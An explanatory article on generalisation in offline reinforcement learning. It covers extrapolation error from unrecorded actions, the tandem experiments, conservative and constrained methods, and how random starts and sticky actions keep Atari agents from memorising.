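# Generalisation in offline reinforcement learning: limited dataset coverage and stochastic environments

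## Learning from a fixed dataset and being tested in the live environment

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a decision-making program, the agent, learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. In the offline form, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a log that another decision-maker produced, and it first acts for itself after training ends.

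Offline reinforcement learning is most clearly appealing where a half-trained agent could do harm. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as examples. The environment in these settings includes patients, students and customers. Accurate simulators of them are hard to build, but logs of past decisions often already exist. Once deployed, the agent meets situations that are missing from the log and has to judge actions that nobody took. Generalisation in offline reinforcement learning is about how well the agent copes with both.

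### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states; a set of actions; transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward for each state and action; a starting-state distribution, from which the environment draws each episode's first state; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

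A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Running a policy once yields a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The agent's objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, since the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Starting states vary, transitions may be random, and experimenters sometimes add randomness deliberately, for instance through sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one just chosen.

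Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a toy example with a column of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top. The agent can move up or down, and the episode ends when it moves up from cell 1 or down from cell 3. Moving down from cell 3 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Suppose each episode starts in cell 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the best policy, which always moves down, the values are these:

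| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Moving down in cell 3 earns the reward of 1 immediately. Moving down in cell 2 earns it one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving down in cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving up in cell 2 leads away from the reward to cell 1, where the best action is worth 0.81, so moving up is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. An agent with these values can act perfectly by picking the action with the larger value in each row.

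### Q-learning and bootstrapping

An agent rarely knows the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate action values from experience. Q-learning does this one transition at a time. When action a in state s has brought reward r and next state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a))

Here η is a step size, and max Q(s′, ·) is the largest current estimate for any action in s′, or zero if the episode has ended. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, ·) is the target, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards it.

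The target itself contains an estimate, so this kind of update is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the return the agent actually earned, which doesn't rely on other estimates but gives results that vary a lot from run to run. In the column of cells, with every entry at 0 and η at 1, the first episode that reaches the reward changes only one entry, setting down in cell 3 to 1. If the agent then walks straight down twice, down in cell 2 becomes 0.9 on the first walk and down in cell 1 becomes 0.81 on the second. Bootstrapping therefore passes values backwards from state to state, including any errors in them.

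The Q-learning update does not depend on how the action was chosen, so the transitions can come from older versions of the policy or, as Murphy points out, from the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning. Offline learning relies on this property. However, the proof that tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values requires the learner to visit every state-action pair infinitely often and to shrink the step size suitably. A fixed dataset violates the first condition for every pair it lacks, and replaying the data never updates the table entries for those pairs.

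### When a neural network replaces the table

A table needs a row for every state. There are 256^7,056 possible greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades, a number with about 17,000 digits, so an agent that plays from images will rarely see the same one twice. Continuous quantities, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, raise the same problem. Practitioners therefore replace the table with a neural network and adjust its parameters to reduce the average squared difference between its output and the Q-learning target over many transitions. The best-known example is the 2015 deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from screen images.

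Unlike a table, which stores each value separately, a neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so every update also shifts its values for inputs that are not in the data. The network's value for an unrecorded input is a guess based on similar inputs, and the guess is good where similar inputs have similar values. Where the data hardly constrain the guess, the result is extrapolation error. *Beyond Static Datasets* (2026) describes its usual form in offline reinforcement learning, in which the network gives wrongly high values to unrecorded actions and receives no feedback from the environment to correct them.

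Murphy's overview repeats an old warning that training can be unstable when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a policy other than the one being trained. Offline Q-learning with a network always combines all three. In a counterexample from 1995, every reward is zero and the approximator can represent the correct value of zero everywhere, but the estimates still grow without limit. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless judged that Q-learning with large networks generally converges in practice. Convergence does not, however, correct values that the data never constrained.

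### The offline setting

Levine and colleagues also give the standard statement of the offline problem. A behaviour policy acts in the environment, producing a dataset of state, action, reward and next-state tuples (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy may be a mixture, and the learner may know nothing about it. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) lists a hand-made heuristic, a human operator and an earlier reinforcement-learning policy as possible sources. The algorithm updates the policy's parameters using this dataset, without interacting with the environment. Experimenters then evaluate the trained policy online by running it in the live environment and averaging its returns. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the policy in the classical formulation as a final, static decision rule, so errors found during online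 evaluation are not used for further training.

In the column of cells, a policy learned from a fixed dataset can do better than the policy that collected it. A behaviour policy that tosses a fair coin in each cell reaches the reward in one episode out of four. The dataset might hold just one of those successful episodes, seven moves long: down, up, down, down, up, down, down. Replaying these seven transitions until the values settle, Q-learning fills five of the table's six entries with exactly the numbers above, and the resulting policy goes straight to the reward every time. The sixth entry, up in cell 1, keeps its starting value because the dataset doesn't contain that move. Zero happens to be correct, but if the table had started at 1, the agent would move up at its first step and end every episode with nothing.

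Some datasets lack the information needed to find the reward. If the behaviour policy always moves up, the log contains only one kind of transition, out of the top of cell 1, and no algorithm can infer from it that a reward lies at the other end. Levine and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that the data reach the high-reward regions.

A policy's visitation distribution is how often it reaches each state, or each state with each action, when it runs in the environment. It can be used to compare what a log contains with what a policy will need. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it separately for each time step, as the probability that the policy is in a given state and takes a given action at that step; pooling the steps gives a single distribution. The coin-tossing policy spends half of its steps in cell 1, a third in cell 2 and a sixth in cell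 3, while the policy that always moves down spends a third in each. Moving down in cell 3, which earns the reward, makes up one in twelve of the coin-tossing policy's steps and one in three of the better policy's, so it is four times rarer in the data than it would be in the better policy's own experience. Dataset coverage is how well the recorded states and actions include those that a good policy would need.

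### How this differs from supervised learning

An image classifier learns from labelled examples and then classifies new examples from the same source. Its answers do not affect which image comes next, so its error rate on held-out data is a reliable estimate of its error rate on new images. By the bound that Jiang and Xie use, an error rate measured on 10,000 held-out images is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

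In reinforcement learning, actions determine which states come next, so the trained policy produces the distribution it is tested on. The policy is also meant to differ from the one that generated the log, since it cannot improve on the recorded behaviour by repeating it. Held-out episodes from the log therefore come from a different policy than the one being tested. Weighting each recorded episode by how much likelier the new policy would have been to produce it can correct for this, but the weights multiply from step to step. If a policy that always moves down is judged on the coin-tosser's data, the weight of an all-down episode doubles with every move, reaching 8 after three moves and more than 10¹⁵ after fifty. Jiang and Xie's bound on the data this method needs also grows exponentially with episode length. Methods built on value functions can avoid this exponential growth, provided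 that the data cover the states and actions the new policy visits.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest offline method, uses no value estimates and trains the policy by supervised learning to output the recorded action for each recorded state. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the usual baseline for other methods. A perfect clone has the same visitation distribution as the behaviour policy, so it encounters few unfamiliar states. However, *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that behaviour cloning often cannot surpass the behaviour policy. For example, a perfect clone of the coin-tosser also tosses a coin and reaches the reward one time in four.

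A clone's small errors can build up. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from 2011. Suppose the log gives the best action for every state in it, and the clone errs with probability ε on states of that kind. A single mistake may take the clone to a state unlike any in the log, where ε no longer bounds its error rate, and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. A mistake at any of the H steps can therefore lead to up to H more, so the upper bound on total mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner could instead visit the states its own policy reaches and receive the right action there, the bound would grow only as Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, H²ε is ten mistakes per episode and Hε is one mistake per ten episodes. Both are worst cases, and mistakes build up much less in an environment where the agent soon drifts back to familiar states.

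### Unseen actions, unseen states, unseen contexts

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) identifies state-action pairs that are poorly represented in the dataset as a key challenge of offline learning. An agent can encounter such pairs through unseen actions, states or contexts. An unseen action is one that the dataset never, or almost never, records in a given state or similar ones, such as up in cell 1 in the seven-move log. An unseen state is one that the agent reaches in evaluation but that lies outside the region the dataset records, as cell 3 would be for an agent whose log stopped at cell 2. An unseen context is a new value of a feature that the environment draws at the start of an episode and then keeps fixed, such as a column with its reward at the top.

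Researchers usually study contexts in games with many levels. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, where the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range. Counting the random seed behind every chance event as part of the context would make any random environment deterministic, but they leave the seed out because nobody controls it outside a simulator. They therefore treat the level as context and chance within an episode as part of the transition probabilities. Murphy likewise separates generalisation across environments from generalisation across the states of one environment, and identifies the need to handle new states as the main bottleneck for current offline methods.

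## Actions the dataset does not contain

In the column of cells, a single move missing from the log could ruin the trained agent. Missing moves also do harm during training. The Q-learning target takes a maximum over every action available in the next state, but the log may contain only one or two of them. The next state always comes from the log, so training needs values for unseen actions but never for unseen states, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

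Taking the maximum over estimated values tends to select actions whose values are too high. Suppose a state offers ten unrecorded actions, each truly worth 1, and the network independently estimates each at either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The errors average zero, yet the largest of the ten estimates is 1.5 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Online Q-learning has this bias too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, points out that offline learning makes it worse, because the selected action may not be in the data.

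### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose the column now has four cells, and moving down out of the bottom cell still gives a reward of 1. The log holds one episode of four moves, all down, so it never records a move up in cell 4. The network's value for that move is 2, but the correct value is 0.81. For simplicity, suppose the other unrecorded values are 0 and no unrecorded value changes during training.

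The target for moving down in cell 3 is 0.9 times the largest value in cell 4. It should be 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the largest value there is 2, so the target is 1.8. The target for cell 2 is then 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, and the target for cell 1 is calculated from that.

| Cell | Down, correct value | Down, learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

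One wrong value for a move that is not in the log has doubled the values of three moves that are. Every recorded transition matches its target exactly, so the training error is zero and does not reveal the mistake. In the live environment, the agent walks down to cell 4, moves up because it estimates that move's value at 2 and the alternative's at 1, and goes back and forth between the two cells until time runs out. The policy that produced the log collected the reward, but this agent never reaches it.

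Unlike an offline learner, an online learner with the same wrong value can test it by acting, and would recover within one episode. It moves up in cell 4, lands in cell 3 and updates the value of that move to 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. The next trip through cell 3 lowers the value there too, and both values keep falling with each try. After four tries, the value of moving up in cell 4 is 0.86, below the value of 1 for moving down, so the agent moves down and takes the reward. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observe that overestimates can even help online, since they send the agent to collect data where its estimates are least certain.

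In a real network the wrong value would not stay fixed, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how it can rise. After a rewarded transition, the update raises the value of the action taken, and the network also raises that action's value in similar states, which often include the next state. The action then tends to have the highest value there, which raises the next target. If the action's values in the two states moved exactly together, they would settle at r/(1 − γ), which is ten times the reward when γ is 0.9. The paper reports signs of this loop in the Atari game *Alien*.

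### Extrapolation error in practice

Fujimoto and colleagues named extrapolation error and attributed it to three sources. The dataset may have no data near the action being evaluated. In a random environment, a few recorded outcomes may not reflect the true probabilities. Training also weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the dataset, so the network may poorly fit the pairs that the new policy would use most.

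They then trained an agent offline to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from three kinds of data: a million varied transitions from another agent's whole training run, a million from an expert, and the experience of an agent that was learning at the same time. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With expert data, it soon stopped acting like the expert because it assigned higher values to actions the expert never took.

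The result with the simultaneous stream is the most puzzling, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one learned to hop.

### The tandem experiments

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied that puzzle in a controlled experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The idea came from a 1963 psychology study in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled its own movement developed adequate vision.

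The reinforcement-learning version pairs an active agent with a passive one that has the same network architecture but different random starting weights. The active agent plays and stores its latest million transitions in a replay buffer. Both agents train on identical batches from this buffer, in the same order, and the passive agent plays only for evaluation. Both use Double DQN, a version of the deep Q-network that reduces overestimation by selecting the next action with one copy of the network and taking its value from an older copy. A run lasts 200 million environment steps.

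Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn properly from data that were sufficient for the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect, and they reproduced it on small control tasks and with a different type of agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. Their values tended to agree more closely for the actions that the active agent preferred than for the rest. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, increasingly so as training went on, but this overestimation cannot explain the results in the other 45 or so.

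*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and Fu, 2019) identified bootstrapping from unrecorded actions as a key source of instability, much as in the four-cell column. Ostrovski and colleagues used the tandem design to test this directly. They computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's networks, so that both agents received the same inputs and targets throughout. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but the gap in score shrank only a little, and the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games.

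A second design, the forked tandem, removes the difference in starting weights. The experimenters train one agent normally, then copy it. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on the resulting data. Although the copy starts as a strong player and learns from data that its own initial policy produced, its score collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games. The collapse was slower when the experimenters froze the replay buffer instead of the policy, probably because the buffer held data from many successive versions of the agent.

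Ostrovski and colleagues also repeated the forked experiment with SARSA, whose target uses the value of the action actually taken next instead of the maximum over actions. In another run, they replaced bootstrapping with regression on the returns the agent had earned. The network's error on the recorded behaviour fell, but its score collapsed just as badly. A passive network trained this way from fresh weights never played better than chance.

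The column shows how this is possible. Regression on returns would give all four recorded moves their correct values, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1, but the agent would still move up in cell 4 because the estimated value of that move would still be 2. Regression removes the maximum from the training target, but the agent still takes a maximum when it acts. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the tandem effect is caused by a network extrapolating from data that cover too few actions, and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

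If that is right, recording more of the less-favoured actions should help. The active agent plays its preferred action except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it acts at random. Raising ε brought the passive agent's score closer to the active agent's, and lowering it widened the gap, although a high ε also made the active agent play worse. A larger replay buffer helped somewhat but mostly delayed the decline. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, which rules out too little training as the cause. In another test, the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's values for every action, including those not recorded. The gap shrank greatly and closed in some games, but part of it remained in others.

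As Ostrovski and colleagues expected, sticky actions made no substantial difference to the gap in the four games they used for most of their tests. This environmental noise can push the agent into different states, but the agent still chooses its usual action in each one, so the noise adds no data on the alternatives.

The passive agent performed about as well as the active one when it shared all the active network's layers except the last and trained only that one, so its failures depend on having a deep network that can generalise differently from the active agent's. The evidence on network size is less useful because the paper's main text associates wider networks with a smaller gap between the agents and deeper ones with a larger gap, while its appendix reports the opposite for the same experiments.

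**Self-generated data.** In the last test, the passive agent also played, and it learned from a mixture of its own data and its partner's. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was its own, and disappeared with an even split. An agent trained this way is no longer learning offline.

Ostrovski and colleagues offer a working conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. This is broader than their evidence, which comes from data generated by a nearly greedy policy or held in a buffer of a million transitions. Other researchers had trained good offline Atari agents on all 200 million transitions of a run, and Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the size of the dataset.

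### What later work has changed

Later experiments have found the same effect in other settings. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) studied groups of agents that explore separately and pool their data, and found that individual members often performed worse than a single agent trained alone. The paper attributes this to the small share of the pooled data that each member generates, and supports the explanation with a tandem experiment in which two agents generate unequal shares of the data.

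*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest follow-up, covering 31 robotics and game tasks. It used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes simulated by that model. The tandem agents scored lower than the active ones, and so did agents given the active agent's full data from the start. Adding about 10 per cent of self-generated data largely restored the score. When the agents collected data only after the model's errors showed that they had reached unfamiliar states, an average of 5.7 per cent was enough.

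Chen and colleagues confirm the effect and its remedy but attribute the effect mainly to unseen states. Errors in the model mislead the policy during training, and in the live environment the policy then takes the agent to states that the data do not cover. To separate the roles of the model and the policy, they gave the passive agents the active agent's model, so that these agents learned only a policy. The performance gap between passive and active agents almost vanished on one hopping task but stayed large on a task with a four-legged body, so neither the model nor the policy accounts for all of it.

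*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) studies value estimates for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Networks made of the most common type of unit extrapolate in a straight line, so if values are rising at the edge of the data, they keep rising beyond it. The researchers trained value networks only on recorded state-action pairs, with no maximum in the target, then searched for the highest-valued actions. In four datasets, the recorded actions averaged 62 to 84 per cent of the greatest possible size, while the highest-valued actions averaged 95 to 99 per cent. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to stabilise training, barely changed this.

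This agrees with the tandem diagnosis, since the error appeared without a maximum in the target. The older account is still common. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes overestimation as an error that enters through an unfamiliar next action and accumulates from update to update. Both mechanisms are real, but the tandem results show that preventing the accumulation is not enough if the agent can still choose an action whose value is poorly estimated.

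### Keeping the policy near the recorded actions

An offline learner cannot gather its own experience, which would be the most effective way to correct its value estimates, but it can avoid actions whose values the data do not support. Fujimoto and colleagues did this by taking the maximum over a restricted set of actions. Their method trains a model to generate actions resembling those recorded in a given state, allows small adjustments to them, and picks the candidate with the highest value. In the four-cell column, the only candidate in cell 4 is down, so the value of 2 never enters a target and the agent never acts on it. They proved that, in deterministic environments small enough for a table, a policy restricted in this way performs at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data.

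A simpler version came from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They started with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains one network to estimate values and another, the policy, to output the action with the highest value. TD3 chooses the policy π that maximises the average of

Q(s, π(s))

over the states in the dataset. Fujimoto and Gu subtract the squared distance to the recorded action a:

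λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. When λ is close to zero, the second term dominates and the result is behaviour cloning. With a large λ, the method is close to TD3. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1, the recorded action is 0.6, and the network's value rises by 1 for each unit that the action increases above 0.6. TD3 alone would choose the limit, 1. With the extra term, the best action is 0.6 + λ/2, which is 0.7 when λ is 0.2. If λ is 0.8 or more, the best action is again 1.

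The change takes one line of code. Together with a rescaling of the inputs, it matched the best offline methods of the time with less than half their running time. However, Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline method they examined, including their own, produced policies whose scores varied widely from one episode to the next, unlike policies trained online. They suspected that the policies were reaching states absent from the data.

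Staying close to recorded actions hurts performance when those actions are poor. If the dataset contains left and right moves equally often in some state, the average squared distance to them is smallest at 0, which means standing still.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning, introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, is a form of pessimism. It leaves the policy unconstrained and instead changes the values by adding a penalty to the usual squared error.

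In the simplest form, the penalty is a constant α times the average value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ. Minimising the total loss pushes those values down, and with a large enough α, every learned value falls below the true one. Levine and colleagues warned that this version tends to underestimate values far too much.

The remedy is to subtract the average value of the recorded actions from the penalty, so that training pushes up the values of actions in the log while it pushes down the others. The last step is to choose μ so that it concentrates on whatever actions currently have high values. In its most common form the quantity to minimise becomes

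α × E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)] + ½ × E[(Q(s, a_data) − target)²]

Here E is an average over the dataset, a_data is the recorded action, and the sum runs over all actions. The log-sum-exp smoothly approximates the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher value than the recorded one.

In cell 4 of the column, where down has value 1 and up has value 2, the log-sum-exp is 2.31 and the bracket is 1.31. Training lowers the value of up and raises the value of down, at first with equal force. The squared-error term keeps the value of down near its target of 1, but no such term applies to up, so its value keeps falling. Once it is below 1, the maximum in cell 4 comes from the recorded move, and the values in cells 3, 2 and 1 return towards 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. A small excess remains, which shrinks as the value of up falls further.

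Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learned value of a policy is no higher than its true value if α is large enough. A smaller α is enough when there is more data. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the log contains every action in each of its states, so it does not directly cover missing actions.

Conservative Q-learning was tested on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets whose scores put an expert at about 100. Where a single policy had produced the data, it roughly matched earlier methods, for example scoring 44.4 against 45.5 on a running robot. Where the data mixed expert and random behaviour, it scored far higher, for example 91.1 on a walking robot, against 2.7 for the best earlier method. Many earlier methods need a model of the behaviour policy, which is difficult to build when several policies produced the data. However, conservative Q-learning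 scored below 10 on three of four robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations.

More recent methods try to apply pessimism more narrowly. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* assigns a very low value to impossible actions that lie 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. This makes the network's estimates fall past the edge of the data, with little effect on values inside the range. Zhang and colleagues use the two value networks that most offline algorithms already train. They take the average of the two estimates, subtract β times half the gap between them, and shift the actions used in training towards higher values of the result. They set β to 1 in every test, which makes the result equal to the smaller estimate. Implicit Q-learning goes further and learns only from recorded actions. Researchers also disagree about whether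 pessimism of any kind stops an agent from generalising to new levels of a game.

### A good action recorded only next door

Policy constraints applied to each state separately fail when the dataset lacks the right action for a state but contains it for neighbouring states. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests this case in an environment called lineworld. The agent starts at the left end of a line of 102 cells and can move up to one cell left (−1) or right (+1) per step. It receives a reward only for reaching the right end and has 105 steps to get there, so it has time for almost no detours.

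The four datasets contain only full steps left or right and become progressively less helpful:

| Dataset | States recorded | Share of moves to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | All | 99% |
| Medium | Odd-numbered | 50% |
| Hard | Odd-numbered | 1% |
| Superhard | All | 1% in odd-numbered states, none in even-numbered ones |

Ran and colleagues trained three methods on each dataset and counted a task as solved only if the agent reached the goal in all 50 test episodes. The 2019 method of Kumar, Tucker and Fu, which keeps the policy within the range of recorded actions, failed on the medium dataset and the harder ones. On the medium dataset it output actions close to 0, the average of left and right. Fujimoto and Gu's method solved the medium task but failed the hard one, where it always moved left because the rewards were too rare for the value term to outweigh the pull toward the recorded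 actions.

Ran and colleagues' own method solved all four. It compares the current state and the policy's proposed action with every state-action pair in the dataset, not just pairs from the same state, and pulls the policy towards the action in the nearest pair. The distance from a proposal (s, a) to a recorded pair (ŝ, â) is the Euclidean distance between (βs, a) and (βŝ, â), where β sets how much differences in state count relative to differences in action.

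In state 50, the superhard dataset contains only left moves. With β = 1 and a proposed action of 0.8, the recorded left move in state 50 is 1.8 away and the recorded right move in state 49 is √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02 away, so the policy moves towards +1. Any proposal above 0.25 also moves towards +1, and any below it moves left. The value estimates therefore only need to raise the proposal above 0.25. With β above 2, the right move in state 49 is never the nearest, and the method goes back to copying the bad action recorded in state 50.

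The choice of β also matters outside lineworld. On a Hopper dataset, values of 1, 2 and 5 worked well. The method did badly at 0.1 because it used actions from states that were too different, and it was too cautious at 1,000. On the standard benchmark, it had the best average score in 13 of 18 tasks. In one mid-sized maze, where an agent has to combine parts of different recorded routes, it scored 82.8, compared with 65.2 for conservative Q-learning and 0 for Fujimoto and Gu's method.

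This idea suits Lineworld because the same action is right in every state. In their analysis, Ran and colleagues assume that values and recorded behaviour change gradually from one state to the next. At a cliff edge or a junction, the nearest recorded pair may contain the wrong action. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) uses neighbours more cautiously, keeping the state fixed and considering only unrecorded actions that lie between or close to recorded ones. If the value of such an action differs too much from that of its nearest recorded neighbour, training pulls it towards the neighbour's value.

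## Random starts and sticky actions

The four-cell column in the previous section had no randomness, yet the trained agent never reached the reward. An agent that repeated the four recorded moves would have collected the reward every time, without estimating any values.

The same trick works in any environment with one starting state and no chance events. The agent replays the actions from the highest-return episode in the dataset and gets the same return in online evaluation. This is open-loop control, because the agent ignores the current state, whereas a closed-loop agent observes each state before it acts. The open-loop agent doesn't need to generalise, because it only visits states that are already in the dataset.

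### Why an Atari game repeats exactly

Atari 2600 games come close to this limiting case. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that the console had no outside source of randomness, so some games used a pseudo-random sequence that always began the same way and advanced once per frame, even on the title screen. Human players took an unpredictable time to start, so play began at an unpredictable point in the sequence. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness. If a program starts on the same frame and presses the same buttons every time, even the bat that steals items in *Adventure* behaves identically in every episode.

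Researchers run these games through the Arcade Learning Environment, software built around an emulator of the console. Resetting the emulator can leave different values in its timers and memory, but the Arcade Learning Environment has code that guarantees a single starting configuration (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*).

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues use an algorithm called the Brute to show how well an algorithm can perform by memorisation alone. The Brute treats every action and screen so far in an episode as the state, so two histories that differ in one early action count as different states even if the game has since returned to the same position. It stores these histories as a tree, with the start of the game at the root and a branch for each action it has tried.

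In a deterministic game, one try is enough to learn what an action does after a given history. At the end of each episode, the Brute works backwards along the branch it has just followed and sets

Q(h, a) = r + γ max Q(h′, ·)

where h is a history, r is the reward that followed action a, and h′ is the history one step longer. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the maximum covers only actions that the Brute has tried. This is an extreme form of pessimism, and in a deterministic game it is safe, since repeating the actions always earns what the tree records. To improve, the Brute plays the best sequence it knows and occasionally inserts a random action, less often in the parts of the tree that it has visited most.

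With only a fixed log, the Brute would replay the best recorded episode. In the three-cell column, it would repeat the seven-move walk with its detours, earning a return of 0.9⁶, or 0.53. It cannot make use of the walk's two visits to cell 1. Q-learning keeps one table row per cell, so it merges the two visits, goes straight down and earns 0.81.

The method is crude, but it beat the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games in an earlier comparison that Machado and colleagues cite. A high score in the deterministic version of these games is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with unfamiliar situations.

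### Random starting states

Two remedies change only how an episode begins. With a no-op start, the episode opens with a random number of "do nothing" actions, commonly up to 30, so the agent takes over at a slightly different moment each time. With a human start, the agent takes over from a position chosen at random from recordings of human play. Human starts test an agent in more varied situations, but they make scores hard to compare. For example, an agent can earn 21 points in a full game of *Pong*, but fewer if it takes over halfway through.

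Hausknecht and Stone tested no-op starts on two agents. One had evolved on deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences of actions. The other had evolved on the same games with one action in 200 replaced by a random one. Up to 499 no-ops changed the memorising agent's score in all 61 games except *Pitfall*, where it scored zero either way. The no-ops also badly hurt the second agent, so Hausknecht and Stone thought the method might be too harsh.

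The memorising agent had trained from a single starting state and saw the others only during testing. An agent that trains with random starts can memorise a separate sequence of actions for each one, because everything after the start is still deterministic. Brute-like methods therefore still perform well with both kinds of random start, and Machado and colleagues list this as a weakness of both.

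### Randomness throughout the episode

Other remedies add randomness throughout the episode. The simplest occasionally replaces the agent's action with a random one, with a small fixed probability. In Hausknecht and Stone's test, a probability of 0.005 was enough to derail the memorising agent. But one random button press can be fatal where the agent has no room for error, such as on a ledge.

Random frame skips instead vary how long each action lasts, within a set range. Atari agents usually choose an action once every four or five frames, and the game repeats it in between, which is known as frame skipping. The agent cannot react to anything that happens during the repeats, and the discount factor needs more careful treatment because each decision covers a different amount of time.

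Sticky actions, the method that Machado and colleagues propose as the standard, resemble one that Hausknecht and Stone had tried. Its single parameter is the stickiness ς, usually 0.25. If the agent chooses action a on some frame and the game executed action b on the frame before, the game now executes

- a with probability 1 − ς = 0.75
- b with probability ς = 0.25

The length of the delay follows from this rule. Suppose the agent has been moving left, switches to right and keeps choosing right. On each frame, the game repeats left with probability 0.25, and once it has executed right, there is nothing else left to repeat. A delay of exactly k frames requires k repeats in a row, with probability 0.25ᵏ, followed by one frame without a repeat, with probability 0.75:

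P(delay = k) = 0.25ᵏ × 0.75

| Delay in frames | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 or more | 0.4% |

The average delay is 0.25/0.75, or a third of a frame. The 2017 preprint swaps the two probabilities in the formula, giving 0.75ᵏ × 0.25, which would make the average delay three frames. The 2018 journal version corrects the error.

The rule combines easily with frame skipping because the random draw happens on every frame. With four frames per decision, a new action has no effect only if the game repeats the old one on all four frames, which happens on average once in 256 decisions.

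The game *Q\*bert* shows why Machado and colleagues prefer this rule to a delay of random length. The player loses a life by jumping off the edge of a pyramid. Under sticky actions, an agent about to land next to the edge can switch to "do nothing" in advance. The old jump command is then still active one frame later with probability 25 per cent, and four frames later with probability 0.4 per cent. If the environment instead fixed a random delay at each choice, the jump command would run until the delay ended, whatever the agent did in the meantime.

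### The previous action becomes part of the state

Under sticky actions, the probabilities of what happens next depend on the last action the game executed, as well as on the current position and the chosen action. To keep the Markov assumption, the state has to include the last executed action, which multiplies the number of states by up to 18, the number of actions on the Atari controller.

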